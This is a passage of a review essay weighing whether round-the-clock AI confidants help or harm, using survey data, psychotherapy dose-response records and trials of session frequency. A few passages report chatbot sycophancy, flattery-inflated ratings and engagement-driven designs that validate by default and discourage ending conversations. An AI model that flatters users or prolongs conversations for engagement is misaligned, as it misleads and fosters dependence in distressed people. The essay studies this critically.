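# Does unlimited access to an AI confidant help or harm? The evidence from therapy dose research, crisis lines and AI trials

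## The question, the terms and the arguments on each side

An AI confidant is any artificial intelligence system that a person turns to for emotional support or company. Some are companion apps such as Character.AI, designed to play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Far more often, the confidant is a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which the person also uses for tasks like recipes and spreadsheets. Both kinds run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce fluent replies. Both reply within seconds at any hour, for as long as the user wants to continue.

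Psychotherapy patients usually have one session of 45 or 50 minutes a week, according to *The hard problem of AI therapy*, an early 2026 essay by the psychologist Josh Lipson. The few patients in classical psychoanalysis may come for three to five hours a week, and people in intensive outpatient or residential programmes may spend one or two dozen hours a week in therapy, mostly in groups. In all these cases, sessions end at a set time, and the aim is to equip patients to manage their lives without therapy. A $20 monthly subscription to ChatGPT lets people talk at any hour, with no set end to a conversation and no planned final session. The question is whether that difference helps or harms people.

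### How many people confide in AI

Estimates for the United States range from 4% to 27% of adults, mostly because pollsters ask about different things. In February 2026, 10% of US adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Use for emotional support falls sharply with age, from 20% of adults under 30 to 13% of those aged 30 to 49 and 2% of those 65 and older, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). The health policy organisation KFF (2026) asked more broadly about any use of AI for mental health information in the past year, and 16% of adults said yes, including 28% of those under 30.

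The 27% figure comes from *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. It covers adult internet users who had used AI in the past six months for any of several personal purposes, including amusement. Two-thirds of this group had used it to entertain themselves. Only 32% had discussed their feelings with it and 20% had turned to it when lonely, or about 9% and 5% of all adult internet users, which is close to Pew's numbers. One in ten American adults seems a fair estimate of how many use AI for emotional support. Within the Elon group, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% Character.AI, so research on companion apps alone covers a small part of this use. In the same group, 39% had told an AI things they would not tell other people.

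Teenagers and young adults confide more. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of a nationally representative sample of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Almost the same proportion, 19.8%, had received professional counselling. Of the chatbot users, 63% had told nobody, and 92% rated the advice somewhat or very helpful, though the RAND researchers caution that flattery may explain some of those ratings. About 43% sought such advice at least monthly and the rest did so less often, so round-the-clock access does not by itself lead to heavy use.

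The pattern extends beyond the United States. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). The polling firm Ipsos BVA surveyed 3,800 Europeans aged 11 to 25 in early 2026, and nearly half had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot (Reuters, *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows*).

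People in distress are more likely than others to confide in AI. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a journal study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had sought emotional support, coping advice or similar help from it. The share was almost half among users in severe psychological distress. This matters for safety, and it also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because the people who confide in AI were worse off than average before they began.

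### Dose, and why hours alone do not describe it

Psychotherapy researchers use the medical term *dose* for the amount of therapy or support a person receives, usually counted in sessions. A dose-response curve shows how improvement, or the chance of improvement, varies with dose. Dose has three parts. *Total contact* is the number of sessions or hours over the whole course of support. *Session frequency* is the number of sessions per week. *Spacing* is how the contacts are spread over time, from massed (close together) to spaced (far apart).

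A single number cannot describe how much someone uses an AI confidant, as two invented users show. Ana talks to an AI for an hour every Sunday evening for twelve weeks. Over the same twelve weeks, Ben has six ten-minute conversations every Thursday between 10 p.m. and midnight. Both have twelve hours of total contact, but Ana's session frequency is one a week and Ben's is six. Ana has nearly a week between conversations, while Ben has about twelve minutes between his on a Thursday night. If Ben moved his six conversations to six different days, the spacing would change but his total contact and session frequency would not.

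A therapist's schedule limits all of this at once. An AI confidant removes the limits together, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered. The distinction also matters for design, because a company that capped use at an hour a day would cut total contact for the heaviest users but would not affect Ben's Thursdays.

### Terms for reading the evidence

Studies measure improvement on different questionnaires, so researchers convert results into an *effect size*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. The symbols d, g and SMD stand for versions of it. Suppose scores on a depression questionnaire have a standard deviation of 6 points, and after two months people with an AI confidant average 12 while people without one average 15. The effect size is 3 divided by 6, or 0.5. Researchers conventionally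 call 0.5 moderate and 0.2 small. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 means that about 69% of the better group do better than the other group's average, compared with 58% for an effect of 0.2 and 50% for no effect.

Such a difference shows the AI's effect only if the two groups were alike to begin with. A *randomised trial* assigns people to conditions by chance, which makes the groups alike apart from chance differences, so researchers can attribute later differences to the condition. Most evidence about heavy users comes from surveys and usage records of people who chose for themselves how much to talk.

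The danger there is *reverse causation*, where distress drives heavy use and heavy use only appears to drive distress. In Gallup's survey, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the researchers wrote, as Gault quotes them, that they could not tell whether loneliness led to AI use or the other way round. Following the same people over time helps. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for twelve months. Lonelier people were more likely to turn to chatbots, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated afterwards, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). The researchers also tracked breakups, relocations and other major events as rival explanations, but an unrecorded change could still have driven both the use and the isolation.

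Judging harm also requires distinguishing reliance from dependence. *Reliance* is regularly turning to a source of help, and it may be healthy or not. *Dependence* is reliance that persists without benefit, or that displaces a person's own coping or other relationships. Someone who talks to an AI every evening after work, sleeps better for it and still rings her sister on Sundays relies on it. If she slept no better and had stopped ringing her sister, she would be dependent on it. A log of her minutes would look the same in both cases. Some users seem unsure which describes them. In the Elon survey, 20% of AI companion users had asked an AI whether they were using AI in a healthy or a dependent way.

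### Lipson's case against unlimited access

Lipson is a postdoctoral fellow at Emory University who also practises as a therapist, and he admits to a professional interest in AI therapy failing. His essay reached a wider readership when the well-known economics blog Marginal Revolution excerpted it as *Why even ‘perfect’ AI therapy may be structurally doomed*. He sets aside the usual complaints by assuming an AI that matches the best human therapists, draws clear boundaries and avoids sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. He still expects it to fail, because "the main problem with AI therapy is that it's too available". His argument is therefore about dose, and examples of terrible or excellent chatbot advice neither support nor refute it.

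Lipson argues that therapy works by alternating sessions with time away from them. The patient leaves with an idea, tries living a little differently for a week, and comes back with the result. People can absorb only so much insight without time to digest it, so talking without breaks may displace the practice that turns insight into change. Lipson also doubts that many people who could talk at any hour would have the willpower to take those breaks.

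The spacing claim would gain support if people randomly assigned to widely spaced sessions were better off some months later than people who had the same number close together. It would lose support if the closely spaced sessions worked as well or better. A trial of weekly against twice-weekly sessions with human therapists has tested part of this. Usage records could help test the willpower claim. Long gaps between conversations, among users who could return whenever they liked, would be evidence against Lipson. His claim would gain support if conversations became more frequent from month to month, at least if the users' troubles were not also getting worse.

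Lipson's most concrete example is an anxious person who asks a chatbot whether they handled an email badly. The answer soothes them, but ten minutes later they worry that the recipient is angry. Then they want the follow-up rewritten, and then ten reasons why sending it does not make them a bad person. The next day, a smaller uncertainty sets them off. This is *reassurance-seeking*, repeatedly asking for comfort or certainty about the same worry because the relief soon fades. Lipson attributes the pattern to reinforcement. Quick relief rewards the asking, so the person asks sooner next time and gets less practice at bearing uncertainty alone. He expects such users to start avoiding situations that offer no instant soothing, and in time to find human relationships inefficient. He also believes the pattern is much more common than the psychotic episodes some people have had while using chatbots,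 but he presents this as a strong impression and gives no count.

If he is right, the same worry should return at shorter and shorter intervals, and people randomly assigned to get instant answers should come to score worse on questionnaires about tolerating uncertainty than people assigned to wait. Unchanged scores would be evidence against him, as would worries that disappear after one good answer. But an AI that is available at three in the morning can still decline to answer the fourth question about the same email. If that were enough to break the cycle, the harm would come from how the AI replies rather than from its constant availability, and the example would no longer support a case against availability itself.

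The next premise is that scarcity makes people value help and use it well. A therapist's time, attention and emotional energy are limited, and patients know this, so they try to make the hour they pay for count. Lipson thinks people evolved to judge value in zero-sum terms, so they take for granted whatever is free and abundant. A trial could test this by giving one group a weekly ration of conversations with an AI and another group unlimited access to the same AI. That would be fairer than comparing paying patients with users of a free chatbot, since people who find the money and sit out the waiting list are probably more motivated from the start. Scarcity would seem to help if the rationed group prepared more, acted more often on what they had discussed, and improved more for each hour of contact. If rationing changed none of this and people simply got less help, the result would count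 against the premise.

Lipson's remaining premise is about markets, and it matters only if unlimited access does some harm that a limit would prevent. He argues that companies have no reason to sell less conversation when more costs them almost nothing, and that customers will not pay extra for a product that does less. He expects regulation to fail too. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar worry, based on interviews, diaries and focus groups with 18 Americans who used general assistants for emotional support. It describes humanlike cues, validation by default and weak ways of ending a conversation as shaping participants' continuing reliance, and traces these features to commercial incentives to maximise engagement. The study can illustrate this pattern but cannot show how common it is, because the sample was small and everyone in it already used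 AI this way at least once a week. In the Elon survey, 27% of AI companion users said that their chatbot sometimes wants to keep them talking.

The incentive may be less one-sided than it looks. On a flat monthly fee, the company pays for the computing behind each extra conversation and earns nothing directly from it, so the conversation is worthwhile to the company only if it keeps the customer subscribed or serves some other purpose. Companies' behavior would settle the matter. A company that introduced limits or break reminders without legal pressure, and kept them after use fell, would be a counterexample to Lipson. If companies added limits only after lawsuits, or quietly removed them once use dropped, that would fit his prediction.

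### The case for access

Lipson concedes that an AI may be a marginal improvement over no therapy for people who previously could not get it. Defenders of access begin there, because many people with mental health needs cannot get therapy. Grohol (2026) collects the figures in *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*. Even in high-income countries, only about a third of people with major depression receive formal mental health care. An older World Health Organization survey found that between 35.5% and 50.3% of serious cases in those countries had gone untreated for the previous year. In a national study of US psychiatry practices, 18.5% of psychiatrists could see new patients, and the median wait for an in-person appointment was 67 days. Cost is also an obstacle. One person whom Vecchione and colleagues interviewed could not pay $200 for therapy and found even a reduced rate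 from the online service BetterHelp too expensive. KFF found that, among people who had used AI for health information of any kind, 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason and 18% gave the lack of a regular provider.

A shortage of care shows that people need help, but not that an AI can provide it. The direct test would be to give an AI confidant to a randomly chosen half of the people on a waiting list and compare the two halves when their appointments came round. Greater improvement in the AI group would support the access argument. The argument would be weaker if having the AI led people to put off seeking treatment, or if most users already had adequate care. The evidence on this last point is mixed. RAND found that young people who had recently spoken with a physician about their mental health were more likely than others to use chatbots for advice. Most participants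 in the study by Vecchione and colleagues used AI to fill gaps left by other support rather than to replace it. The researchers add that what looks like overreliance may reflect the failure or absence of that support.

Some of those gaps arise because people need help outside office hours, when their therapist is unavailable. Human services have long recognised this. Volunteers and professionals staff crisis lines through the night, and some therapists who practise dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment that teaches skills for managing intense emotion, take coaching calls between sessions. Lipson mentions these calls as an exception to the weekly frame, and adds that the therapists guard their limits closely because they fear too much reliance. Crisis lines face a similar problem with *frequent callers*, people who contact a line very often. The threshold for counting as a frequent caller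 ranges from 8 to 20 or more calls a month.

The argument from office hours would be stronger if people with access at night were calmer the next day, or had fewer emergencies, than similar people without it. Users' reports of relief would not be enough, because much acute distress eases by morning whether or not anyone answers. Evidence that late conversations made people lose sleep, or kept them dwelling on a worry they would otherwise have dropped, would count against the argument.

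Access also depends partly on embarrassment. Grohol cites an experiment in which people disclosed more sensitive information, including symptoms of depression, to a computer agent than to a human interviewer, although they knew it was a machine. One participant in the study by Vecchione and colleagues confided in the chatbot rather than in friends because friends get tired of complaints. In the Ipsos BVA survey, 51% of young Europeans found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 37% with a psychologist and 68% with friends. The case for access would be stronger if easy disclosure to an AI led people to tell a friend or a clinician. If they told only the AI, the benefit would be harder to separate from the displacement that defines dependence.

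The last argument for access is that help is easiest to use in the situation that calls for it. A patient who learns in a session how to slow a panic attack may have to remember the method days later, on a crowded train and in a different state of mind. An AI can take her through it on the train. It can also rehearse a hard conversation with her an hour before she has it, and in the Elon survey 53% of AI companion users said that they turned to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people. This argument conflicts directly with Lipson's view that the patient does the real work during the week without the therapist, since defenders of access think that is when she most needs someone to help her do it.

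An experiment could test the two views against each other. Researchers would teach all participants the same skills, then give half of them an AI to coach them as situations arise and the other half the same coaching at a fixed hour each week. Later, they would take the AI away from both groups. If the on-demand group used the skills more often while they had the AI, that would show that people use help in the moment. The results after the AI was removed would be more informative. If the on-demand group kept using the skills unaided, the AI had helped them practise, but if they stopped, or coped worse than the weekly group, they had been relying on the AI to cope.

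## Number of sessions and improvement in routine therapy records

Clinics have counted therapy sessions for decades, and many also ask clients to fill in symptom questionnaires during treatment. These records are the largest body of evidence on dose. They mainly cover total contact and, to a lesser extent, session frequency. Most clients stopped when they or their therapists chose, so any link between sessions and improvement is hard to interpret.

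### Howard's dose-response curve

The psychologist Kenneth Howard and three colleagues published the founding study in 1986, using 2,431 cases from 15 earlier studies. They treated one session as equivalent to one unit of medication (Payne, Stringer and colleagues, 2025, *Reviewing methodological approaches to dose-response modelling in complex interventions*) and estimated what share of clients would have improved after a given number of sessions. *Dose-Effect Relationship in Routine Outpatient Psychotherapy* (Stulz, Lutz and colleagues, 2013) gives the rates in the second column below. The third column divides each rise by the number of sessions it took.

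| Sessions | Clients measurably improved | Gain per added session |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 15 percentage points |
| 4 | 41% | 5.5 points |
| 8 | 53% | 3 points |
| 26 | 75% | 1.2 points |

Between the eighth session and the twenty-sixth, each extra session adds less than a tenth of what each of the first two added. The curve is log-linear, meaning that improvement rises in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of the number of sessions, so each doubling of the dose adds about the same amount. In Howard's figures a doubling adds about 12 percentage points, and a simplified formula comes within about one point of all four rates:

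share improved (%) ≈ 18 + 12 × log₂(number of sessions)

Under the formula, increasing sessions from 2 to 4 has the same expected gain as increasing them from 26 to 52, which takes 26 more sessions instead of two. The formula fails at high doses because it passes 100% at about 114 sessions, so it shouldn't be applied to a person who has hundreds of conversations.

Howard and colleagues suggested 26 sessions as a reasonable limit for rationing therapy, because further sessions produced so little improvement for their cost. The literature review *How Do Time Limits Affect Our Psychotherapies* points out that their estimates did not represent the most that therapy could achieve.

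### What counts as improvement

The number of sessions people seem to need depends heavily on how researchers define improvement. Most use two definitions from Jacobson and Truax (1991). *Reliable change* is a change in a questionnaire score that is too large for measurement error to explain. *Clinically significant improvement* also requires the client's score to move from the range typical of people in treatment into the range typical of everyone else.

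Stulz and colleagues calculate the smallest reliable change for a questionnaire scored from 0 (extreme distress) to 4 (no distress). Scores in the general population have a standard deviation of 0.47, and the questionnaire's reliability, a measure of consistency on which 1 is perfect, is 0.91. The smallest reliable change is therefore 1.96 × √2 × 0.47 × √(1 − 0.91), or 0.39 points. The last two terms give the typical error in a single score, and √2 allows for error in both the first score and the last. Multiplying by 1.96 means that error alone would produce a change this large, up or down, only about one time in twenty. To show clinically significant improvement, a client must also finish above 2.94. Of more than 6,000 clients, 62.6% showed reliable improvement and 42.0% showed clinically significant improvement.

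*Blending low- and high-intensity cognitive–behavioural therapy in NHS Talking Therapies* sets out similar rules for England's public therapy service. A client has reliably improved if their score falls by at least 6 points on a depression questionnaire, the PHQ-9, or at least 4 points on an anxiety questionnaire, the GAD-7. To have reliably recovered, they must also finish below the clinical threshold on both, which is 10 for depression and 8 for anxiety. For example, a client with little anxiety throughout whose depression score falls from 21 to 13 has reliably improved but not recovered. If the score falls from 11 to 8 instead, the client finishes below the threshold, but the change is too small to count as reliable improvement or reliable recovery.

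Patients take more sessions to improve when improvement is defined more strictly. Lambert, Hansen and Finch analysed data from more than 10,000 patients in *Patient-focused research* (2001) and required clinically significant improvement. Half the patients reached it within 21 sessions, and the researchers predicted that it would take more than 40 sessions for 75% to do so. Under Howard's looser standard, the same percentages had improved after about 8 and 26 sessions.

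### Estimates of the optimal dose

Robinson, Delgadillo and Kellett (2019), in *The dose-response effect in routinely delivered psychological therapies*, reviewed 26 studies of dose in routine care and found the same flattening curve in most of them. They define the optimal dose as a range that begins when at least half of the people who will respond have done so and ends when response rates level off. For most clients, they put this range at 4 to 26 sessions.

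The range is wide partly because clients and treatments differ so much. People with mild to moderate depression or anxiety who receive guided self-help seem to need 4 to 6 sessions, while the estimate for psychosis goes up to 30. The highest estimates come from a study of one therapist's clients, two-thirds of whom had a personality disorder. Half of the clients would need 42 sessions to show reliable change and 54 to show clinically significant improvement. Some symptoms also respond faster than others. In a 1994 study that the review covers, half of clients had recovered from acute symptoms by session 5 and from chronic ones by session 14. For problems rooted in character, fewer than half had recovered after 52 sessions. In studies of people with eating disorders or intellectual disabilities, longer therapy was not associated with better outcomes.

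Researchers can get different answers even from the same data. Snell and colleagues (2001) found that gains slowed at 8 to 12 sessions, but estimated that half the clients would need 16 sessions to reach clinically significant improvement.

The studies have serious weaknesses. More than half took place in university counselling or training centres, and only five adjusted adequately for other differences between clients. Many of the clinics capped the number of sessions, which could make the benefits seem to run out sooner than they do. None of the studies had an untreated comparison group. People tend to seek therapy when they feel worst, so some of the steep early improvement would probably have happened without it. Because the studies can't establish how much of the improvement the sessions caused, the figure of 4 to 26 sessions is best read as a description of when improvement usually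 shows up in clinic records.

### Weekly and fortnightly sessions

On Howard's curve, eight sessions count as the same dose whether they take two months or four. In *The relationship between session frequency and psychotherapy outcome in a naturalistic setting*, Erekson, Lambert and Eggett (2015) examined session frequency using 17 years of records on 21,488 clients of a university counselling centre. Clients who came about once a week improved faster than those who came about once a fortnight. But according to a summary in *Session Frequency and Psychotherapy Outcome in a Naturalistic Setting* (Rodriguez and Slavin-Mulford, 2018), the two groups were equally likely to have reached reliable change or clinically significant improvement by the end of therapy.

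Robinson and colleagues report that fortnightly clients needed more sessions than weekly clients to reach the same result. This is weak evidence against Lipson's claim that much of the benefit of therapy comes from the time between sessions. If he is right, fortnightly clients might be expected to get more from each session, because they had twice as long to try things out. But nobody assigned the clients to a schedule, and those who came every week may have been more motivated or had more free time.

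Later student records show the same pattern. *Psychotherapy dose, clinical outcome, and academic withdrawal at university counseling centers* (2026) covers 16,197 students at 85 American centres who had ten or fewer sessions. Students who attended more sessions, and those with fewer days between sessions, reported larger falls in distress. *Trajectories of change in weekly and biweekly therapy* (2023) compared 886 weekly clients with 1,753 fortnightly ones and found early improvement in 17.6% of the weekly group and 13.5% of the fortnightly group. But frequent sessions may not suit everyone. A small minority in each group got worse before they got better, and in that minority the weekly clients got worse by more. They made up only 4% of the weekly group, or about 36 people, so this result is tentative and needs checking in larger samples.

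### The good-enough level model

The British psychologist Michael Barkham and his colleagues offered another explanation for Howard's curve, which seems to show that therapy becomes less effective as it goes on. Their *good-enough level model* grew out of *Dose-effect relations in time-limited psychotherapy for depression*, their 1996 study of clients assigned to 8 or 16 sessions. In this model, people stay in therapy until they feel well enough, so the length of therapy reflects how fast they recover. In the dose-response model, by contrast, the number of sessions determines how much they improve.

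An invented example shows how this could produce a flattening curve. Carla, David and Ewa each start therapy 12 points away from feeling well on a symptom questionnaire. Carla improves by 3 points a session, David by 1 and Ewa by half a point. Each keeps improving at their own rate until well, then stops therapy and stays well. Carla therefore finishes after 4 sessions, David after 12 and Ewa after 24.

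| After session | Carla's total gain | David's total gain | Ewa's total gain | Group average | Average gain per session since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 24 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0.17 |

Nobody's progress slows before they are well, but the average gain per session drops from 1.5 points to 0.17 because fewer of the three people are still improving. The average also falls among only the people still in therapy, from 1.5 to 0.75 to 0.5, because the fastest improvers leave first.

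If the clinic's manager capped therapy at session 12 because the group average rises little after that, Ewa would have to leave halfway to feeling well. Her next 12 sessions would have helped her as much as her first 12, so a flattening average does not prove that further sessions are wasted.

The example also shows why a long course of therapy can look harmful when it is not. If the clinic capped therapy at 16 sessions, Ewa would leave having gained 8 points, while Carla would have gained 12 points in 4 sessions. In the clinic's records, the client with the most therapy would have improved least. But Ewa would have gained only 2 points if she had stopped after 4 sessions, as Carla did.

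This pattern appears in real records. *Physical long-term conditions and the effectiveness of England's NHS Talking Therapies programme* covers 17,739 patients in a South London borough who had at least one long-term physical illness. Each additional session was associated with a recovery rate about 9% lower, even after the researchers adjusted for initial symptom severity. Patients in the more intensive tier of treatment had a recovery rate 44% lower than those in the lighter tier. Services tend to send their hardest cases to the intensive tier, so this difference doesn't show that intensive treatment stops people recovering. The figure for extra sessions has the same weakness. Payne and colleagues compare the problem to drug trials in which doctors can raise the dose as needed. Patients who need higher doses tend to improve less, which makes the higher doses look less effective than they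 are.

### How the two models fare against the records

Bone, Delgadillo and Barkham (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Good-Enough Level (GEL) Literature*, combined studies that grouped clients by length of therapy. They found no overall link between length and outcome, as the good-enough level model predicts. The estimated correlation was −0.24, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.70 to 0.36, so the data are compatible with a strong negative link or a moderate positive one. There was better evidence that clients who stayed longer improved more slowly. These clients also had somewhat worse symptoms at the start.

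One of the largest studies of this kind, by Stiles, Barkham and Wheeler (2015), covered 26,430 patients of British therapy services. About 60% recovered, and patients who had fewer sessions were slightly more likely to recover, according to the National Elf Service, a website that summarises mental health research. The researchers use the term "responsive regulation" to mean that patients and therapists watch for improvement and end therapy when it seems sufficient. But the study included only patients whose therapy had a planned ending, and it left out 49,618 people who had no final questionnaire. Many of those people may have given up while still unwell, so leaving them out will tend to make ending therapy early look like a sign of success.

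Stulz and colleagues tested both models on 6,375 clients, 94% of them at college counselling centres, who filled in a questionnaire at every session. They grouped clients by total number of sessions and followed each group's progress over the first 20 sessions. In every group, a flattening curve fitted the scores better than a straight line did. Because the clients in each group all left at about the same time, the departure of fast improvers does not fully explain the flattening. The steady progress of Carla, David and Ewa is therefore a simplification that most real groups do not match.

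Speed of improvement nevertheless varied with length of therapy, as the good-enough level model predicts. Clients who left after 3 sessions had improved at well over twice the pace of those who stayed for 26 or more. But many people who left early were not well. The share of clients with clinically significant improvement rose from 32.1% among those who had 3 sessions to 63.1% among those who had 18 to 20, then fell to 48.1% among those who had 26 or more. Some clients probably left early because they felt better and others because therapy was not helping, and session counts do not distinguish the two groups. Stulz and colleagues conclude that services should decide the length of therapy by each client's measured progress instead of fixing a number of sessions in advance.

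Bone and colleagues settle on a compromise they call "boundaried responsive regulation": people improve at different speeds, but most of those who improve do so within the range that dose-response studies describe. That seems the fairest reading of the records. Progress often slows, but the slowing looks greater than it is because people who improve quickly leave therapy sooner.

### Time to response in depression

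The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Patient and course of care factors impacting time to response and remission* (Forand, Nettiksimmons and colleagues, 2026), which followed 7,161 adults with at least moderate depression through up to 48 sessions of online therapy in a year. The median time to a first response, defined as a drop of at least half in a patient's depression score, was 6 sessions. Among patients who responded, 81.9% had done so by session 12 and 96.0% by session 24.

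The 96% is a share of responders, and 32.1% of patients never responded during the study, so only about 65% of all patients had responded by session 24. At that point, 778 people were still in therapy without having responded, and the published percentages imply that roughly 195 of them, or one in four, responded later. Late responders are a small share of everyone who began therapy, but a one-in-four chance is substantial for someone deciding whether to continue.

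A first response could also be brief, since one good week counted. Of the patients who responded, 81% were still in therapy at least four sessions later, and 53% had kept their response. The median of 6 sessions is therefore how long people took to feel much better once, and lasting improvement may take longer.

Forand and colleagues think uniform session limits are probably inadequate. In their model, a patient with few complications has an 81% chance of responding within 12 sessions, compared with 47% for a patient with severe depression, chronic pain and several diagnoses. Among people who had not responded by session 24, none of the characteristics recorded at the start helped to predict who would respond later. Those whose scores had already fallen somewhat, or had moved up and down from week to week, were more likely to respond than those whose scores had barely changed. The researchers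 advise therapists to review treatment at session 24 and consider a different approach for patients whose symptoms have stayed high. The lead authors work for Two Chairs, which provided the therapy and has a commercial interest in arguments against session limits. Still, their recommendation is close to the one that Stulz and colleagues reached with a different group of clients.

### The distance from therapy records to an AI confidant

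No routine therapy records cover daily or unlimited contact. Some clinics let clients continue for as many sessions as they liked, but the clients still came by appointment, usually once a week or less. In the sample that Stulz and colleagues studied, the median client had 5 sessions and the longest course was 86. A person who talked to an AI once a day would pass 86 conversations in under 13 weeks. In *Lower versus higher frequency of sessions in starting outpatient mental health care*, Tiemens, Kloos and colleagues grouped patients by how many sessions they had in their first three months. The share who improved rose from 50.3% of patients with 1 to 3 sessions to 75.2% of those with more than 12, a group that starts at about one session a week. Ben's six conversations in one evening are far outside the range of these data. Researchers also haven't shown that ten minutes of chat about an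 email is equivalent to a fifth of a therapy session.

The reasoning about who stays and who leaves applies to AI confidants better than the numbers do. If people stop talking to an AI once they feel better, the remaining users will be those who recover more slowly or have worse troubles. Heavy users who report worse wellbeing would then be in Ewa's position, and we could not tell from their scores alone whether the conversations were hurting them, helping them slowly or doing nothing.

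But the good-enough level model also assumes that people stop when they are well enough, which may be less true of people using an AI. Each session with a human therapist costs money and takes time, and the therapist can suggest an ending, whereas an AI subscription has no planned final session. *Beyond Usage Time*, a paper on software that delivers therapy, argues that use beyond a plateau tends to add little and that pushing people to continue can tire them. Some users of AI confidants may gradually stop once they feel better, just as therapy clients do. Therapy records cannot show how many would, because the people in them always had some other reason to stop.

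## Trials of how often, how closely spaced and how long therapy is

Clients and their therapists chose most of the schedules in routine records, so a schedule may have helped a client or only suited one who was already improving. Several research teams avoided this problem by assigning patients to schedules at random. Most of them gave every patient about the same number of sessions and varied how far apart the sessions were. Among studies of human care, these trials come closest to testing Lipson's claim that people need time away from therapy to change.

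### Once or twice a week for depression

*The effects of once- versus twice-weekly sessions on psychotherapy outcomes* (Bruijniks, Lemmens and colleagues, 2020) reports the first randomised trial of session frequency in depression. The trial assigned 200 adults at nine Dutch mental health centres to one or two sessions a week. About half received cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change habits. The others received interpersonal psychotherapy, which focuses on relationships. The twice-weekly group had 16 sessions in eight weeks, and the weekly group had 16 in sixteen weeks. Everyone could then have up to four more sessions, one every fortnight.

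The researchers expected the faster schedule to work better because they thought patients would forget less between sessions, and that patients who remembered more would learn the skills of therapy better. Lipson, by contrast, thinks a week between sessions gives patients time to absorb them.

Six months after starting, patients scheduled for two sessions a week had improved by 3.85 points more on the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 63, than those scheduled for one. The gap was the same for CBT and interpersonal therapy. Reliable change, defined here as a fall of at least 9 points, was also more common with two sessions a week than with one, at 60% against 44% in CBT and 53% against 32% in interpersonal therapy. But only 18% to 33% of patients in the four groups reached the researchers' threshold for remission, and the difference between schedules on that measure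 could easily have been chance.

The published effect size for the 3.85 points is 0.55, which is probably too high. It implies a standard deviation of 7 points, apparently an estimate from the researchers' statistical model. Patients' actual scores at the first session had a standard deviation of about 10.5. Dividing 3.85 by 10.5 gives an effect size of about 0.37, between small and moderate.

Fewer patients were counted as dropouts on the faster schedule (16 of 96) than on the weekly one (32 of 104). Only 14 of these 48 withdrew or lost touch. Another 20 switched to a different treatment or changed their antidepressants, and 9 never began.

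In *Long-term outcomes of once weekly v. twice weekly sessions*, Bruijniks, Hollon and colleagues (2024) followed the same patients until two years after they started.

| Months after starting | Extra improvement with two sessions a week | Published effect size |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.85 points | 0.55 |
| 9 | 3.17 points | 0.42 |
| 12 | 0.72 points | 0.09 |
| 24 | 1.46 points | 0.15 |

Only the differences at 6 and 9 months are statistically significant, meaning larger than chance would usually produce. The advantage shrank because the weekly patients' average scores kept falling between month 6 and month 24, while the twice-weekly patients' scores stayed about level. Extra therapy for the weekly group doesn't seem to explain this, because patients in the two groups were about equally likely to have had further treatment after the trial. Relapse rates did not differ significantly between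 the groups.

This result counts against the strong version of Lipson's claim. If longer gaps had produced deeper change, the weekly patients should have been doing better than the others after therapy ended, but they only caught up. One of eleven secondary measures, a rating of how happy patients felt that day, did favour the weekly patients at two years, but one such result out of eleven is not surprising. The case for frequent sessions is also modest, and rests on patients feeling better sooner and being more likely to finish therapy. Depression scores were missing for 75 of the 200 patients by month 24, so the researchers could have missed a small lasting difference in either direction.

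The six-month result is harder to interpret because the groups were compared on a fixed date but finished treatment at different times. Treatment lasted 113 days on average for twice-weekly patients and 170 days for weekly patients. At six months, the typical twice-weekly patient had therefore been without a therapist for about ten weeks and the typical weekly patient for about two, and some weekly patients were probably still in treatment. Part of the twice-weekly group's early advantage may come only from having finished first. But the twice-weekly patients kept their gains through those ten weeks, which would be odd if frequent contact had taught them to rely on the therapist.

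Bosmans, Bruijniks and colleagues (2023), in *Cost-effectiveness of twice-weekly versus once-weekly sessions*, concluded that twice-weekly sessions were not cost-effective over the first year. The combined cost of health care, informal care and lost work was €2,065 higher per patient than with weekly sessions, though the difference was not statistically significant. The therapy itself accounted for only €193 of the difference. The twice-weekly group happened to include more patients with very high costs, some of them for psychiatric admissions.

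The cost analysis also shows that total contact differed slightly, averaging 16.5 sessions on the faster schedule and 14.7 on the slower one. This probably matters little, because the six-month result held when Bruijniks and colleagues adjusted for the number of sessions.

Many patients do not want more frequent therapy. Thirty people who qualified for the Dutch trial refused to join because they did not want sessions more often. *Treatment preferences and their determinants among adults with depression or anxiety*, a systematic review, includes a study in which 85% of participants chose weekly therapy and 15% chose two sessions a week. Lipson doubts that people with unlimited access would have the willpower to hold back. These patients did, but they may not show the same restraint with an AI confidant, because opening an app takes much less effort than getting to a 45-minute appointment.

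### Frequency compared across trials

Before the Dutch trial, researchers had looked for an effect of frequency by comparing trials with one another. The method is *meta-regression*, which treats each trial as a data point. In its simplest form it fits a line through the results, giving more weight to the more precise trials:

effect size = a + b × (sessions per week)

The slope b estimates how much larger the effect tends to be in trials that offered one more session a week. Researchers can add other features of the trials, such as the type of comparison group, to the equation and see whether b stays the same.

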